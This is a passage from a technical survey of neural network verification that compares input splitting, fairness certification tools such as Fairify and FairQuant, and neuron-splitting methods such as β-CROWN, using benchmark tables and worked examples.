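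One symbolic pass gives an upper bound of 1.5. If the verifier halves x repeatedly and looks at the piece nearest x = 1, the upper bound after n halvings is

(2^n + 2)/(2^n + 1).

The bound falls to 1.33, then 1.2, and is about 1.001 after ten halvings, but it never reaches 1. Halving y as well doesn't help. The proof fails because the margin is zero. If the property allowed outputs up to 1.01, seven halvings of x would be enough.

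A single cut along the line y = x settles the original property. On one side the neuron is always active and the output is y, on the other it is inactive and the output is x, and neither x nor y can exceed 1.

Hjort and Rezine's tool, DCut, finds such cuts from the linear bounds on an unstable neuron. The neuron is certainly active where its lower bound is positive and certainly inactive where its upper bound is negative. In deeper layers, a third piece may lie between these two, where the neuron's state is still unknown. This resembles splitting on neurons, but DCut turns each choice into a cut through the input region.

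Symbolic bounds work on boxes, so DCut rotates the coordinates to make the cut parallel to a side, then uses a linear-programming solver to find a box containing the piece. This box can include points outside the piece, and in the example it again gives an upper bound of 1.5. DCut therefore records that the neuron is now active and repeats the pass in the original coordinates, which proves the property.

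### Fewer pieces can take longer

All three methods reduce the number of pieces but increase the work on each one. The total time falls only if the number of pieces shrinks by a larger factor than the time per piece grows.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, a tool from 2018, on ACAS Xu. DCut analysed fewer pieces in 93.53% of all queries but was faster in only 11.58%. On one query for the third property, DCut closed 64 pieces and ReluVal closed 33,000. On a query for the first property, the figures were 17,532 and 621,592. Hjort and Rezine attribute DCut's slower times to the linear-programming solver. More than 90% of the queries also took DCut less than ten seconds, so there was often little time to save. They compared DCut with no other tool and don't guarantee that DCut always terminates.

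For CORA, Koller and colleagues ran the same tool with and without input refinement. The averages below include only queries that both versions solved.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Average pieces without and with refinement | Average time without and with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLL Verify Bench | 2 | 117.6 and 110.8 | 18.7 s and 36.1 s |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 38.0 and 31.5 | 0.4 s and 0.7 s |
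| ACAS Xu | 5 | 1,611 and 652 | 0.7 s and 0.8 s |
| safeNLP | 30 | 4,402 and 1,530 | 1.6 s and 0.3 s |
| CORA image classifiers | 784 and 3,072 | 3.5 and 1 | 4.9 s and 0.1 s |

Refinement made the average run slower on the three benchmarks with the fewest inputs. Plain splitting was already fast on ACAS Xu and LinearizeNN, and on the lattice networks refinement removed only 6% of the pieces. But the longest ACAS Xu run fell from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds, so refinement may be worthwhile when the hardest queries determine whether a run finishes. On the image classifiers, refinement raised the share of queries solved from 40.0% to 81.1%. The increase came entirely from finding more counterexamples, and the number of proofs stayed at 18.

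Computing each smaller box exactly removes slightly more of the input but takes far longer than CORA's approximate method. On 45 ACAS Xu queries, the exact method reduced the average number of pieces from 277.6 to 277.0 and increased the average time from 1.0 to 823 seconds.

On NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks used inside computer systems, Clip-and-Verify reports that α,β-CROWN without clipping needed 4,440,252 pieces and 1,581 seconds to prove 194 queries. With complete clipping, it proved the same number with 52% fewer pieces but took 80% longer, at 2,846 seconds. The figures without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition and may reflect different hardware. Comparing the two kinds of clipping avoids this problem. In this comparison, relaxed clipping takes place after each split, so the tool can shrink each half separately.

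| Benchmark | Clipping | Pieces | Total time | Time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN4Sys | Relaxed | 2,300,894 | 1,166 s | 507 µs |
| NN4Sys | Complete | 2,141,288 | 2,846 s | 1,329 µs |
| ACAS Xu | Relaxed | 2,557,715 | 150 s | 59 µs |
| ACAS Xu | Complete | 1,533,068 | 169 s | 110 µs |
| LSNC (controller stability) | Relaxed | 66,412,652 | 98 s | 1.5 µs |
| LSNC (controller stability) | Complete | 5,334,421 | 84 s | 15.8 µs |

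On NN4Sys, complete clipping removed only 7% more pieces than relaxed clipping, and the time per piece was 2.6 times as long. On LSNC, it reduced the number of pieces by a factor of 12, but each took almost 11 times as long, so the total time fell by only 14%.

Complete clipping was worth the extra computation on harder control problems. Zhou and colleagues tested stability properties of a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, over large regions of its state space, with a three-day limit. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN timed out. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours after 2.6 billion pieces, and complete clipping in 22 hours after 1.1 billion. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished within the limit, in 29 hours.

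## Fixed and adaptive splitting compared on the same networks

The most direct comparison of fixed and adaptive input splitting is between Fairify and FairQuant. Kim and colleagues, who wrote FairQuant, ran both tools on 32 networks. FairQuant certified a larger share of the domain on every one, usually within seconds. But the tools differ in more than how they split the input, so this result alone doesn't show that adaptive splitting scales better.

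### How the comparison worked

Twenty-five of the networks came from the Fairify study by Biswas and Rajan. Because these were small and mostly had one or two hidden layers, Kim and colleagues trained seven more, with up to 10,000 neurons. They trained them on Compas, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend.

Each tool had 30 minutes per network on a machine with two CPUs and 4 GB of memory. The researchers don't explain this choice. To match earlier work, they used age as the protected attribute for the bank-marketing and German credit data, gender for the census data and race for Compas. They kept Fairify's default piece sizes for Fairify's own networks. For Compas, they set the maximum interval size to 2 so that Fairify would not get stuck on any one piece, which gave 20 pieces. For FairQuant, they set a maximum depth of 20 and a sampling depth of 15, which keeps runs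 short.

The table shows nine of the 32 networks. It counts only hidden neurons, so BM4 has 300 here and 318 in Biswas and Rajan's results.

| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Neurons | Fairify time | Fairify certified | FairQuant time | FairQuant certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM6 | 16 | 2 | 18 | 12 min | 69.41% | 0.44 s | 96.44% |
| BM4 | 16 | 3 | 300 | 35 min | 3.72% | 71.12 s | 87.03% |
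| GC1 | 20 | 1 | 50 | 32 min | 0% | 9.73 s | 32.67% |
| GC4 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 4 min | 99.00% | 0.29 s | 99.65% |
| AC12 | 13 | 9 | 45 | 30 min | 0.02% | 0.91 s | 70.82% |
| AC4 | 13 | 2 | 200 | 36 min | 0% | 8 min | 24.79% |
| compas-1 | 6 | 2 | 24 | 17 min | 80.00% | 0.01 s | 97.27% |
| compas-5 | 6 | 10 | 2,000 | Timed out | 0% | 5.24 s | 98.23% |
| compas-7 | 6 | 10 | 10,000 | Out of memory | 0% | 101.25 s | 97.59% |

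The pattern is similar across all 32 networks. The medians below are calculated from the published results.

| Dataset | Networks | Fairify, median certified | FairQuant, median certified | FairQuant, range of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 8 | 13.0% | 93.8% | 0.4–71 s |
| German credit | 5 | 0% | 58.4% | 0.3–32 s |
| Census | 12 | 0.01% | 62.7% | 0.9 s–8 min |
| Compas | 7 | 0% | 97.8% | 0.01–101 s |

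FairQuant also found counterexamples on all 32 networks, while Fairify found them on 20.

### Why a small network can be harder than a large one

FairQuant took nearly five times as long on AC4, which has 200 neurons, as on compas-7, which has 10,000, and it certified only a quarter of AC4's domain. The main reason is that AC4's domain needed far more pieces. FairQuant found counterexamples in 61,324 separate pieces, and a search that ends with that many must analyse at least 122,647 in total. Each analysis took about 4 milliseconds or less on average, much less than an analysis of compas-7 takes.

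Neuron count is also a poor predictor of certified share and running time within a single dataset. Among the German credit networks, FairQuant certified 99.80% of the domain in 1.24 seconds for GC5, which has 124 neurons in five layers, but 32.67% in 9.73 seconds for GC1, which has 50 neurons in one layer. GC5 may give almost everyone the same decision, which would make it easy to certify. GC4 and GC5 have the highest certified shares and the lowest accuracies (70.67% and 69.33%) of the five German credit networks.

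A low certified share can also mean that the network really is unfair. FairQuant proved 24.79% of AC4's domain fair and found no piece in which every pair received unequal treatment, so the true fair share could be anywhere from 24.79% to just under 100%. Kim and colleagues don't report an estimate of that share, but running AC4 on a few thousand random pairs would give one and help show how much of the uncertified share comes from loose bounds.

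### The largest networks have a tiny domain

Every network in the comparison with more than 300 neurons was trained on Compas. Figures from Kim and colleagues imply that the Compas domain contains only about 624 pairs of people who differ in race alone, though they don't state the domain's size.

On compas-1, FairQuant found 17 counterexamples and classed 2.72% of the domain as unfair. On compas-5, it found 11 and classed 1.76% as unfair. These percentages would be expected if each counterexample were one unfair pair out of 624, and the same is true for the other five Compas networks. Four yes-or-no attributes and one attribute with 39 possible values would give this number, since 2^4 × 39 = 624.

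With so few pairs, FairQuant can keep halving until each piece contains a single pair, well before it reaches its depth limit. This would explain why it left nothing undecided on any Compas network. It would also mean that the 97.59% for compas-7 is the exact share that is fair, not just a lower bound.

A domain this small doesn't need a verifier, because running the network on all 1,248 individuals and comparing the decisions would give the same answer. If the ten layers of compas-7 are equally wide, each run takes about 9 million multiplications, so checking everyone takes about 11 billion, which an ordinary processor can do in seconds.

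The 10,000-neuron result didn't require adaptive splitting. A fixed grid with one pair per piece would have only 624 pieces, while splitting adaptively down to single pairs takes up to 1,247 analyses.

The Compas results are still useful for measuring the time per piece. The compas-5 and compas-7 networks both have ten layers, but compas-7 has five times as many neurons. With equal layer widths, it has about 25 times as many weights, and FairQuant took 19 times as long. This suggests that the time per piece grows roughly in line with the number of weights. The results provide little evidence of how the number of pieces grows with network size, because the small domain limits that number.

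The extra neurons also did not improve accuracy. The 10,000-neuron network classified 72.49% of test cases correctly, compared with 73.46% for the 24-neuron network.

### What Fairify's grid could have certified

Biswas and Rajan built Fairify to decide whether a piece is fair, not how much of it is, so Kim and colleagues calculated Fairify's certified share from the number of proved pieces. No verifier can certify a whole piece that contains a counterexample, so the counterexamples set an upper limit on what any tool could certify using Fairify's grid without further splitting.

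The next table calculates this limit for five networks, assuming that all pieces are the same size.

| Network | Proved by Fairify | Contains a counterexample | Undecided | Limit for this grid | Certified by FairQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GC3 | 3.0% | 96.5% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 58.44% |
| BM6 | 69.4% | 30.4% | 0.2% | 69.6% | 96.44% |
| GC4 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% | 99.65% |
| BM4 | 3.7% | 0.8% | 95.5% | 99.2% | 87.03% |
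| AC4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 24.79% |

On GC3 and BM6, Fairify decided almost every piece, so its slow solver lowered the certified share by at most half a percentage point. FairQuant certified a larger share because it divided the pieces that contained counterexamples and certified the fair parts.

This comparison is good evidence that smaller pieces help, but not that choosing them adaptively helps. On GC3, FairQuant found counterexamples in 25,963 pieces, so it analysed at least 51,925 in total, while Fairify's grid had 201. A fixed grid with tens of thousands of pieces would also have separated many fair areas from the counterexamples.

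On BM4 and AC4, by contrast, Fairify found few or no counterexamples but left nearly all the domain undecided because it ran out of time. Most of the other networks are similar, so the main issue for them is the speed of the analysis.

### The effect of the analysis method

Fairify relies on the Z3 solver and FairQuant on symbolic intervals. According to ICSE (2023), the conference that published Fairify's code package, Fairify is written in Python, while FairQuant is written in C and uses an optimised library for matrix arithmetic.

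AC4 gives a rough idea of how much these differences matter. In Biswas and Rajan's original run, Fairify tried only eight pieces in half an hour. FairQuant's method takes at most about 4 milliseconds per analysis, so it could process all 16,000 pieces of Fairify's fixed grid in about a minute, though it might leave many of them undecided.

The slow analysis also hurt Fairify's results on Compas, where its 20 pieces contained about 31 pairs each. On compas-2, which has 124 neurons, Fairify ran for 31 minutes without deciding any of the pieces. Checking one piece by brute force takes about 62 runs of the network.

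Fairify failed on the three largest networks while pruning them, running out of time on compas-5 and out of memory on compas-6 and compas-7. With equally wide layers, the weights of compas-7 take up about 36 MB at four bytes each, less than 1% of the machine's memory. The memory failures therefore reflect how Fairify stores and prunes a network more than any limit on fixed partitioning. More memory might have let it finish pruning, though it had already failed to decide any pieces on much smaller Compas networks.

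In their conclusion, Kim and colleagues credit symbolic analysis with making FairQuant more scalable and refinement with making it more accurate. They therefore do not attribute all of the improvement to adaptive splitting, and saying that refinement scales better is a stronger claim than theirs.

They also tested α,β-CROWN by joining two copies of each network, one for each protected group. It found counterexamples within seconds but then stopped, so it gave no certified share. This may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a network is unfair anywhere. It also means that a general-purpose verifier does not always take as long as Fairify on these networks.

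### Adaptive splitting with a solver

*DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines adaptive splitting with the solver Marabou. It passes two joined copies of the network to Marabou and halves any piece that Marabou doesn't prove fair.

The solver slows down on larger networks even with adaptive splitting. In one test, it checked whether Compas networks were biased by race among women under 25. For networks trained on an unbiased version of the data, the average time rose from 0.16 seconds with 40 hidden neurons to 70 seconds with 80 and 213 seconds with 120. Each average covers ten networks.

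Xie and colleagues compared DeepGemini with Libra, the tool that limits both piece size and the number of unstable neurons. They trained four Compas networks of each size, all with five hidden layers, and gave each tool 30 minutes. The table shows the average certified share for each of two rules that DeepGemini used to choose inputs, both mixed with random choices.

| Hidden neurons | DeepGemini, input sensitivity | DeepGemini, important neurons | Libra |
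|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.4% | 48.1% | 0% |
| 75 | 69.9% | 70.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 58.2% | 50.1% | 21.6% |
| 150 | 30.9% | 35.8% | 0% |
| 250 | 50% | 29.2% | 0% |

The Libra figures warrant some caution because they average 14.3%, while the paper's text gives 26.79%. The researchers also used Libra's default settings, and changing these can greatly alter the share it covers. They attribute Libra's poor results to a long preliminary analysis that left little time for checking fairness.

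DeepGemini's rule for choosing which input to halve mattered less than one might expect. On networks with four layers of 15 neurons, random choice sometimes beat the guided rules, and no rule was best throughout. Xie and colleagues recommend trying random choice first because it needs no tuning. The splitting rule made a large difference for CORA on ACAS Xu, so the DeepGemini result may not apply to other tools or properties.

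Kim and colleagues did not run DeepGemini. They argued that it shares Fairify's limitations because it relies on a solver, and that it had been tested only up to around 250 neurons. They also described Fairify as the only available tool for this kind of certification, although Xie and colleagues had published DeepGemini's code. Running DeepGemini would have helped separate the effect of splitting from that of the analysis method.

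### Later comparisons and replications

A comparison on tree ensembles, which are classifiers that add up the results of many decision trees, suggests that adaptive halving isn't always the best way to divide an input domain. In *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) built CegarQuant, a general version of the splitting loop that DeepGemini and FairQuant use on neural networks. They found that CegarQuant scaled poorly, and it gave only a lower bound on the fair share.

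Their alternative, BoxQTE, uses the boxes that the trees create. All inputs in a box follow the same path through each tree, so the model gives them the same output. BoxQTE uses a solver to find pairs of boxes that contain unfair treatment, then measures their size. Zhao and colleagues report that it was faster and more effective than CegarQuant, and it gives upper and lower bounds at any point in a run. Its boxes are fixed before the analysis, but they follow the model's boundaries instead of a regular grid. The linear pieces of a ReLU network, by contrast, are usually not boxes.

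Fixed partitioning can also succeed on a whole domain when the network is easy enough. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) describes a training method that starts from a network designed to be fair. Fairify proved all of these starting networks fair over the entire input space. They were not the finished classifiers, but the result shows that using a fixed grid does not always lead to the low certified shares Fairify gets on other networks.

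PyFair, described in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), divides the problem differently. It runs the network on a concrete input, then uses a solver to find inputs that follow unexplored branches. If it explores every branch under an exact encoding without finding unfair treatment, it has proved the network individually fair, but if it stops early, it has only tested the network.

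*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SABRE, a tool that splits on the difference between a neuron's values in two runs. In tests on 817 queries about global robustness, which requires similar inputs to produce similar outputs throughout a region, SABRE solved more queries than methods that split on individual neurons. The tests used ACAS Xu and image networks, so they do not show how SABRE would compare with FairQuant on fairness.

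Little independent evidence exists on the original comparison. The conference awarded badges to Kim and colleagues' code for being available, functional and reusable, but the badges don't certify that anyone has reproduced the results. Chameleon's *Fairify Artifact* (2025) repackages Fairify's code for a shared research computing platform, which makes replication easier.

The FairQuant study partially replicates Fairify's own results. Fairify decided 508 pieces of BM5 in both studies. Its count was 119 in the original study and 105 in the new one on BM7, and 31 and 23 respectively on BM4. The smaller machine therefore doesn't seem to have severely disadvantaged Fairify on these networks. On AC9, however, the count fell from 741 to about 228, possibly because of a different protected attribute or the slower machine.

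### An experiment that would isolate the effect of splitting

To find out whether adaptive splitting scales better, researchers would need to run the same analysis on both a fixed and an adaptive partition. The fairness tools leave one of the four main combinations untested on these networks.

| Analysis | Fixed partition | Adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | Fairify | DeepGemini |
| Symbolic intervals | Not tested | FairQuant |

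The simplest way to fill the gap would be to turn off FairQuant's splitting and run its analysis once on each piece of a fixed grid. Both runs should get the same total time, because comparing 201 fixed pieces with more than 50,000 adaptive ones mostly measures the effect of piece size. Running both versions on networks with the same inputs but different widths would show whether the advantage of adaptive splitting grows with network size.

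The test should also include a fixed grid that makes more cuts along the inputs that affect the output most. Otherwise, adaptive splitting might perform better just because it avoids splitting unimportant inputs, which a well-chosen fixed partition can do too.

Researchers could run the same test on a solver with Marabou, because the initial time limit in its Split-and-Conquer mode determines whether the partition is fixed or adaptive. With DeepGemini's two-copy encoding, they could compare both strategies on the same fairness queries by changing only that setting.

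*Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* reports the nearest existing result, a large saving over a uniform grid. This supports adaptive splitting much more directly than the comparison between Fairify and FairQuant does. But it comes from one small random network, so it can't show how the advantage changes as networks grow.

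## Splitting on neurons instead of inputs

Halving inputs stops being useful when there are hundreds of them. Ten levels of halving can reduce all five inputs of an ACAS Xu network to a quarter of their range. In a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, ten levels leave at least 774 pixels with their full range, and most unstable neurons stay unstable. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* adds that in a large network, inputs make up only a small share of the places where a verifier could split.

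Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split on neurons. Splitting on a ReLU neuron creates one case for inputs that turn it off and another for inputs that turn it on. The neuron is linear in each case, so it no longer adds relaxation error.

### Bound, split, bound again

The search uses the same branch-and-bound loop as adaptive input splitting, but after a failed proof the verifier splits on an unstable neuron. It adds the neuron's off and on cases to its list and bounds each one.

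The two-input network from Swisa and Katz, for example, outputs −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. Suppose the output must never exceed 0.1. One pass with the best slope gives an upper bound of 2/3, so the verifier has to split.

Splitting on the second neuron resolves the query without further splits. If that neuron is off, the output is −ReLU(2x₁), which is never positive. If it is on, the output is −ReLU(2x₁) + x₁ − x₂. Replacing the remaining ReLU with its lower line x₁ gives an upper bound of −x₂, which is at most 0.

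Starting with the first neuron takes longer. If it is off, x₁ is at most 0, so the second neuron is off too and the output is 0. If it is on, the upper bound is still 0.5, and the verifier has to split again.

Swisa and Katz use the same network with a different property, which requires the output to stay above −0.5. Here the first neuron is the better one to split on, because the verifier can immediately rule out violations in its off case, while both cases of the second neuron contain violations. The best split therefore depends on the property as well as the network.

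### Putting a split into bound propagation

A split on a neuron usually cuts the region at an angle. Ordinary bound propagation can't use such a cut, so it still bounds everything over the whole box. Earlier tools passed each case to a linear-programming solver, which handles the extra condition but is slow and hard to run on a GPU.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by adding a multiplier, β, for each split neuron. In the example, suppose the first neuron is off, so that 2x₁ ≤ 0. The verifier wants an upper bound on the second neuron's input, x₁ − x₂. For any β of at least 0, the term −β(2x₁) is zero or positive wherever the condition holds. Adding it can only raise the value:

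x₁ − x₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ − 2βx₁.

The right-hand side is linear, so its maximum over the whole box is easy to find.

| β | Right-hand side | Upper bound over the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| 1/4 | x₁/2 − x₂ | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | −x₂ | 0 |
| 1 | −x₁ − x₂ | 1 |

Every row is a sound bound. The third row also proves that the second neuron is off.

In a larger network, β-CROWN works backwards from the output as CROWN does. To find a lower bound, it adds β to a split neuron's coefficient if the neuron is off and subtracts β if it is on, then continues to the previous layer. It tunes the β multipliers and the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent. It can stop after a few steps because any β of 0 or more gives a sound bound.

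If the bounds on the hidden neurons stay fixed, the best multipliers and slopes give exactly the same bound as the linear program. β-CROWN can also tune the hidden bounds, which sometimes makes it tighter than the linear program. The multipliers also help rule out combinations of neuron states that no input produces. For such a combination, the lower bound can rise without limit, which shows that the combination is impossible and can be discarded. Plain CROWN can't detect impossible combinations, so a complete verifier built on it still needs a linear-programming solver.

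The method suits GPUs because each pass consists mainly of matrix multiplications with the same weights, and the tool can process many cases in one batch. The table shows results on three networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, with 100 queries per network and a one-hour limit per query. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which neurons to split, explained below.

| Bounding method and rule | Base: time, branches, timeouts | Wide: time, branches, timeouts | Deep: time, branches, timeouts |
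|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 s, 1,021, 36% | 2,871 s, 813, 49% | 2,751 s, 401, 39% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s, 509,609, 6% | 118 s, 217,691, 3% | 6.1 s, 205, 0% |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s, 208,018, 3% | 78 s, 116,913, 2% | 5.7 s, 41, 0% |

On the Base network, the first method took about 2.3 seconds per branch and β-CROWN with the same rule took about 0.44 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues reused the linear-programming results from an earlier publication, so different hardware may explain part of this gap.

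### How the number of cases grows

If every path needs k splits, the search ends with 2^k closed cases. Splitting every path once more doubles that number, while splitting just one adds a single case. β-CROWN processed branches on the Base network about 5,000 times faster, which allows only about 12 more complete levels of splitting in the same time.

A simplified calculation shows why a slightly wider network can be much harder to verify. Suppose 40 unstable neurons each loosen the output bound by 0.1, for a total of 4, and the margin is 3. The verifier must remove a looseness of 1, which takes ten splits on every path, or 1,024 closed cases. With 10 per cent more such neurons (44) and the same margin, it needs 14 splits on every path and 16,384 cases, 16 times as many.

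The same calculation shows why the verifier doesn't need to split most unstable neurons. In the 40-neuron network, it leaves 30 unsplit on each path. If five neurons contributed 0.2 each and the other 35 shared the remaining 3, splitting those five would be enough, and the search would end with 32 cases. Splitting one neuron can also make others stable, as in the small example.

Depth also adds splits, because loose bounds in early layers make more of the later neurons unstable. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the search trees of α,β-CROWN on two digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer. The tree size was 163 with two layers and 2,535 with four, an increase equivalent to about four extra levels of splitting in a balanced tree. Both sizes are far below the 2^512 patterns that the smaller network's neurons allow.

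Wang and colleagues' results on fully connected digit classifiers show a similar effect. An image is undecided if β-CROWN did not prove the network robust on it and an attack did not change the network's classification of it.

| Neurons per layer | Layers | Proved robust | Not fooled by the attack | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 69.9% | 84.2% | 14.3% |
| 100 | 8 | 62.0% | 82.0% | 20.0% |
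| 200 | 5 | 77.4% | 90.1% | 12.7% |
| 200 | 8 | 73.5% | 91.1% | 17.6% |

At both widths, the share of undecided images is about five percentage points higher for the deeper network. The box sizes came from earlier studies, so the rows for 100 and 200 neurons may not be comparable.

Depth doesn't always make a query harder. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* that the Deep photograph classifier has 6,756 ReLU neurons and the Base one has 3,172. Yet β-CROWN with FSB averaged only 41 branches for Deep and more than 200,000 for Base. Each query had its own box size, so these averages don't isolate the effect of depth.

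### Choosing which neuron to split

The most thorough rule, called full strong branching, tries every possible split and keeps the one that tightens the bounds most. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) rejects this as impractical for neural networks. With 6,000 unstable neurons, choosing a single split would require 12,000 bounding passes.

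BaBSR replaces these passes with a quick estimate of how much each split would improve the output bound. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) takes the few neurons with the best BaBSR scores, bounds the cases each split would create, and splits on the best one. On the Base network, FSB reduced the number of branches by 59% and the time by 48%. On Deep, it reduced branches by 80% but time by only 7%, because those queries were already quick.

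In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extend this by simulating two levels of splits instead of one. Each simulation takes longer, so they use it only near the top of the tree, where a poor choice affects the most cases. In the verifier Marabou, they score a split by how many other neurons it stabilizes. If it stabilizes *a* neurons in one case and *b* in the other, the score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Stabilizing five in each case scores 2.3, while stabilizing nine in one case and one in the other scores 0.8, because the harder case would still need many more splits.

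The simulations can also prove facts that hold without any split. If one neuron is on both when a second neuron is on and when it is off, the first is on everywhere, and the verifier never has to split it. Davis and colleagues use this in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, whose changing slopes can make bounds looser after a split. They report solving 57% more queries at best across their tests.

In *DEEPSPLIT*, Henriksen and Lomuscio (2021) estimate a split's effect on later neurons without simulating the split. Suppose an early neuron adds an error of 0.5 to a later neuron's upper bound of 2. They assume that splitting the early neuron would remove a quarter of the later neuron's error, so DeepSplit adds a quarter of the later neuron's score to the early neuron's own. They switched off one part of the tool at a time on a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons.

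| Version | Queries solved | Time | Average branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75 | 31.6 s | 8,643 |
| Looser treatment of split conditions | 75 | 184.7 s | 82,966 |
| No score for effects on later neurons | 75 | 429.9 s | 174,040 |
| No backward bounds | 72 | 5,568.3 s | 1,470,569 |

Ignoring the effects on later neurons when choosing which neuron to split multiplied the number of branches by 20, and removing the backward bounds multiplied it by 170. On this network, good bounds therefore mattered even more than a good choice of neuron.

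Other researchers have trained the splitting rule. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) trains a graph neural network to imitate strong branching. Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning. Their agent first learns to imitate existing rules, then trains on its own. The penalty for each split is the number of splits below it in the search tree, divided by the largest number possible.

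Swisa and Katz tested the agent on ACAS Xu inside Marabou, with a limit of one hour per query. On 170 safety queries, the agent timed out 23 times, BaBSR 25 times and Polarity 27 times. Polarity prioritizes neurons whose bounds are evenly balanced around zero. The agent's average time was 10% below Polarity's. On 2,970 local robustness queries, the agent timed out 122 times and Polarity 144 times, and the agent's average time was 6% lower.

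Each agent took about two hours to train. At these rates, an agent saves that much time after about 90 safety queries or 350 robustness queries, so training one makes sense only for someone with many related queries. Swisa and Katz did not test the method on image networks, where verifiers depend most on neuron splitting.

### Searching in a better order

Proving a property requires verifying every case, so their order makes little difference. If the property is false, however, one counterexample ends the search, and checking the cases in a good order can uncover it early.

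Zhang and colleagues' tool, Oliva, first checks the cases it ranks as most likely to contain a counterexample. It ranks each case by how many neurons have already been split and how badly the bounds fail. The bounds are less loose after many splits, so a failed bound is more likely to reflect a real violation. A second version sometimes picks a lower-ranked case at random, mostly early in the search, because the ranking may be misleading.

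The researchers tested 690 robustness queries on two digit classifiers and three photograph classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Oliva's first version solved 539 queries, α,β-CROWN solved 307, and a baseline with Oliva's bounds and splitting rule but no special order solved 276. The median speed-up over this baseline was 2.2 times, and the largest was 81 times. The gains came from queries with counterexamples, while proofs took about as long as with the baseline.

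The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less reliable, because the machine had an eight-core processor and α,β-CROWN is designed for GPUs. Ren and colleagues also obtained a different result on 500 queries for the same five networks. In that test, α,β-CROWN proved 364 queries and found counterexamples to 7, while Oliva proved 284 and found counterexamples to 44. Oliva is therefore a good choice for finding counterexamples, but not necessarily for proving that none exist.

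### Skipping cases and learning from closed ones

Ren and colleagues save time by splitting several neurons at once and skipping the cases in between. This works because the lower bound usually rises along a path until it reaches zero and the case closes. Suppose the bound starts at −2 and reaches −1.5 after three splits. At that rate it would reach zero after 12 splits, so the tool jumps to the twelfth. If that case closes, the tool searches back for the earliest point on the path that also closes. A shorter path saves time because the verifier must still check the opposite case at every split along it.

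On the same 500 queries, this method reduced α,β-CROWN's time by an average of 17% to 29%, depending on the network. In the worst case it took 16.7% longer because it had jumped too far. A simpler version that doubles the size of each jump saved about 4%. Since one more split on every path doubles the work, even a 29% saving offsets only about half a split.

Conflict learning uses the reasons earlier cases closed to close new ones. Suppose a case with neuron A off, B on and C off closes, and the analysis shows that B's state made no difference. The verifier can then record that no counterexample has both A and C off. If it later reaches a case with A, B and C all off, it can close it without another pass. This saves the most passes when the same combination of states appears in many parts of the tree.

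The verifier NeuralSAT uses this approach, which comes from solvers for logical formulas. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it solved 343 of the 690 queries, 36 more than α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT also searched for counterexamples with a random attack before starting a proof, so the difference does not measure the benefit of conflict learning alone.

### Tighter limits on a few neurons

A verifier can also reduce the number of splits by tightening the bounds in each case. Cutting planes are extra linear constraints that remove impossible points from the relaxation without excluding any real behaviour. One example is the joint constraint on the small network's two neurons, which lets the verifier decide that network without any split. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) combines constraints on several neurons with neuron splitting.

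Tighter constraints take time that the verifier could use for more splits. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN, which computes fast bounds and splits many times, with PRIMA, which computes tighter bounds from multi-neuron constraints and doesn't split. On the digit classifier with eight layers of 200 neurons, β-CROWN proved 73.5% of images robust in an average of 95 seconds, and PRIMA proved 62.4% in 395 seconds. The gap was smaller on a larger photograph classifier, where β-CROWN proved 51.6% and PRIMA proved 48.3%.

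Spurious-region guided refinement takes the part of the relaxation that appears to violate the property, tightens the neuron bounds for that part only, and repeats until none of that part remains or progress stops. Clip-and-Verify applies a similar idea to the input region.

Shmuel and Katz's partial method selects two or three neurons from one layer, constrains them jointly, and repeats this for up to ten rounds. A group of two needs four constraints, a group of three needs 20, and a group of four would need 72. Marabou uses the method only before the first split, because repeating it for every case would take too long. The table shows how many queries Marabou solved with a limit of almost four hours per query. Leaky ReLU is a variant of ReLU that lets through a small part of a negative input.

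| Digit classifier | Queries | Single-neuron limits | Joint limits for a few neurons | Joint limits for nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, multiplication and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
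| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |

On the five-layer network, ordinary limits were almost enough. On the eight-layer network, they failed on two thirds of the queries, but a few joint constraints were enough to solve nearly all of these. Constraining nearly every neuron usually took too long, although it solved the most queries on the softmax network.

### Choosing between inputs and neurons

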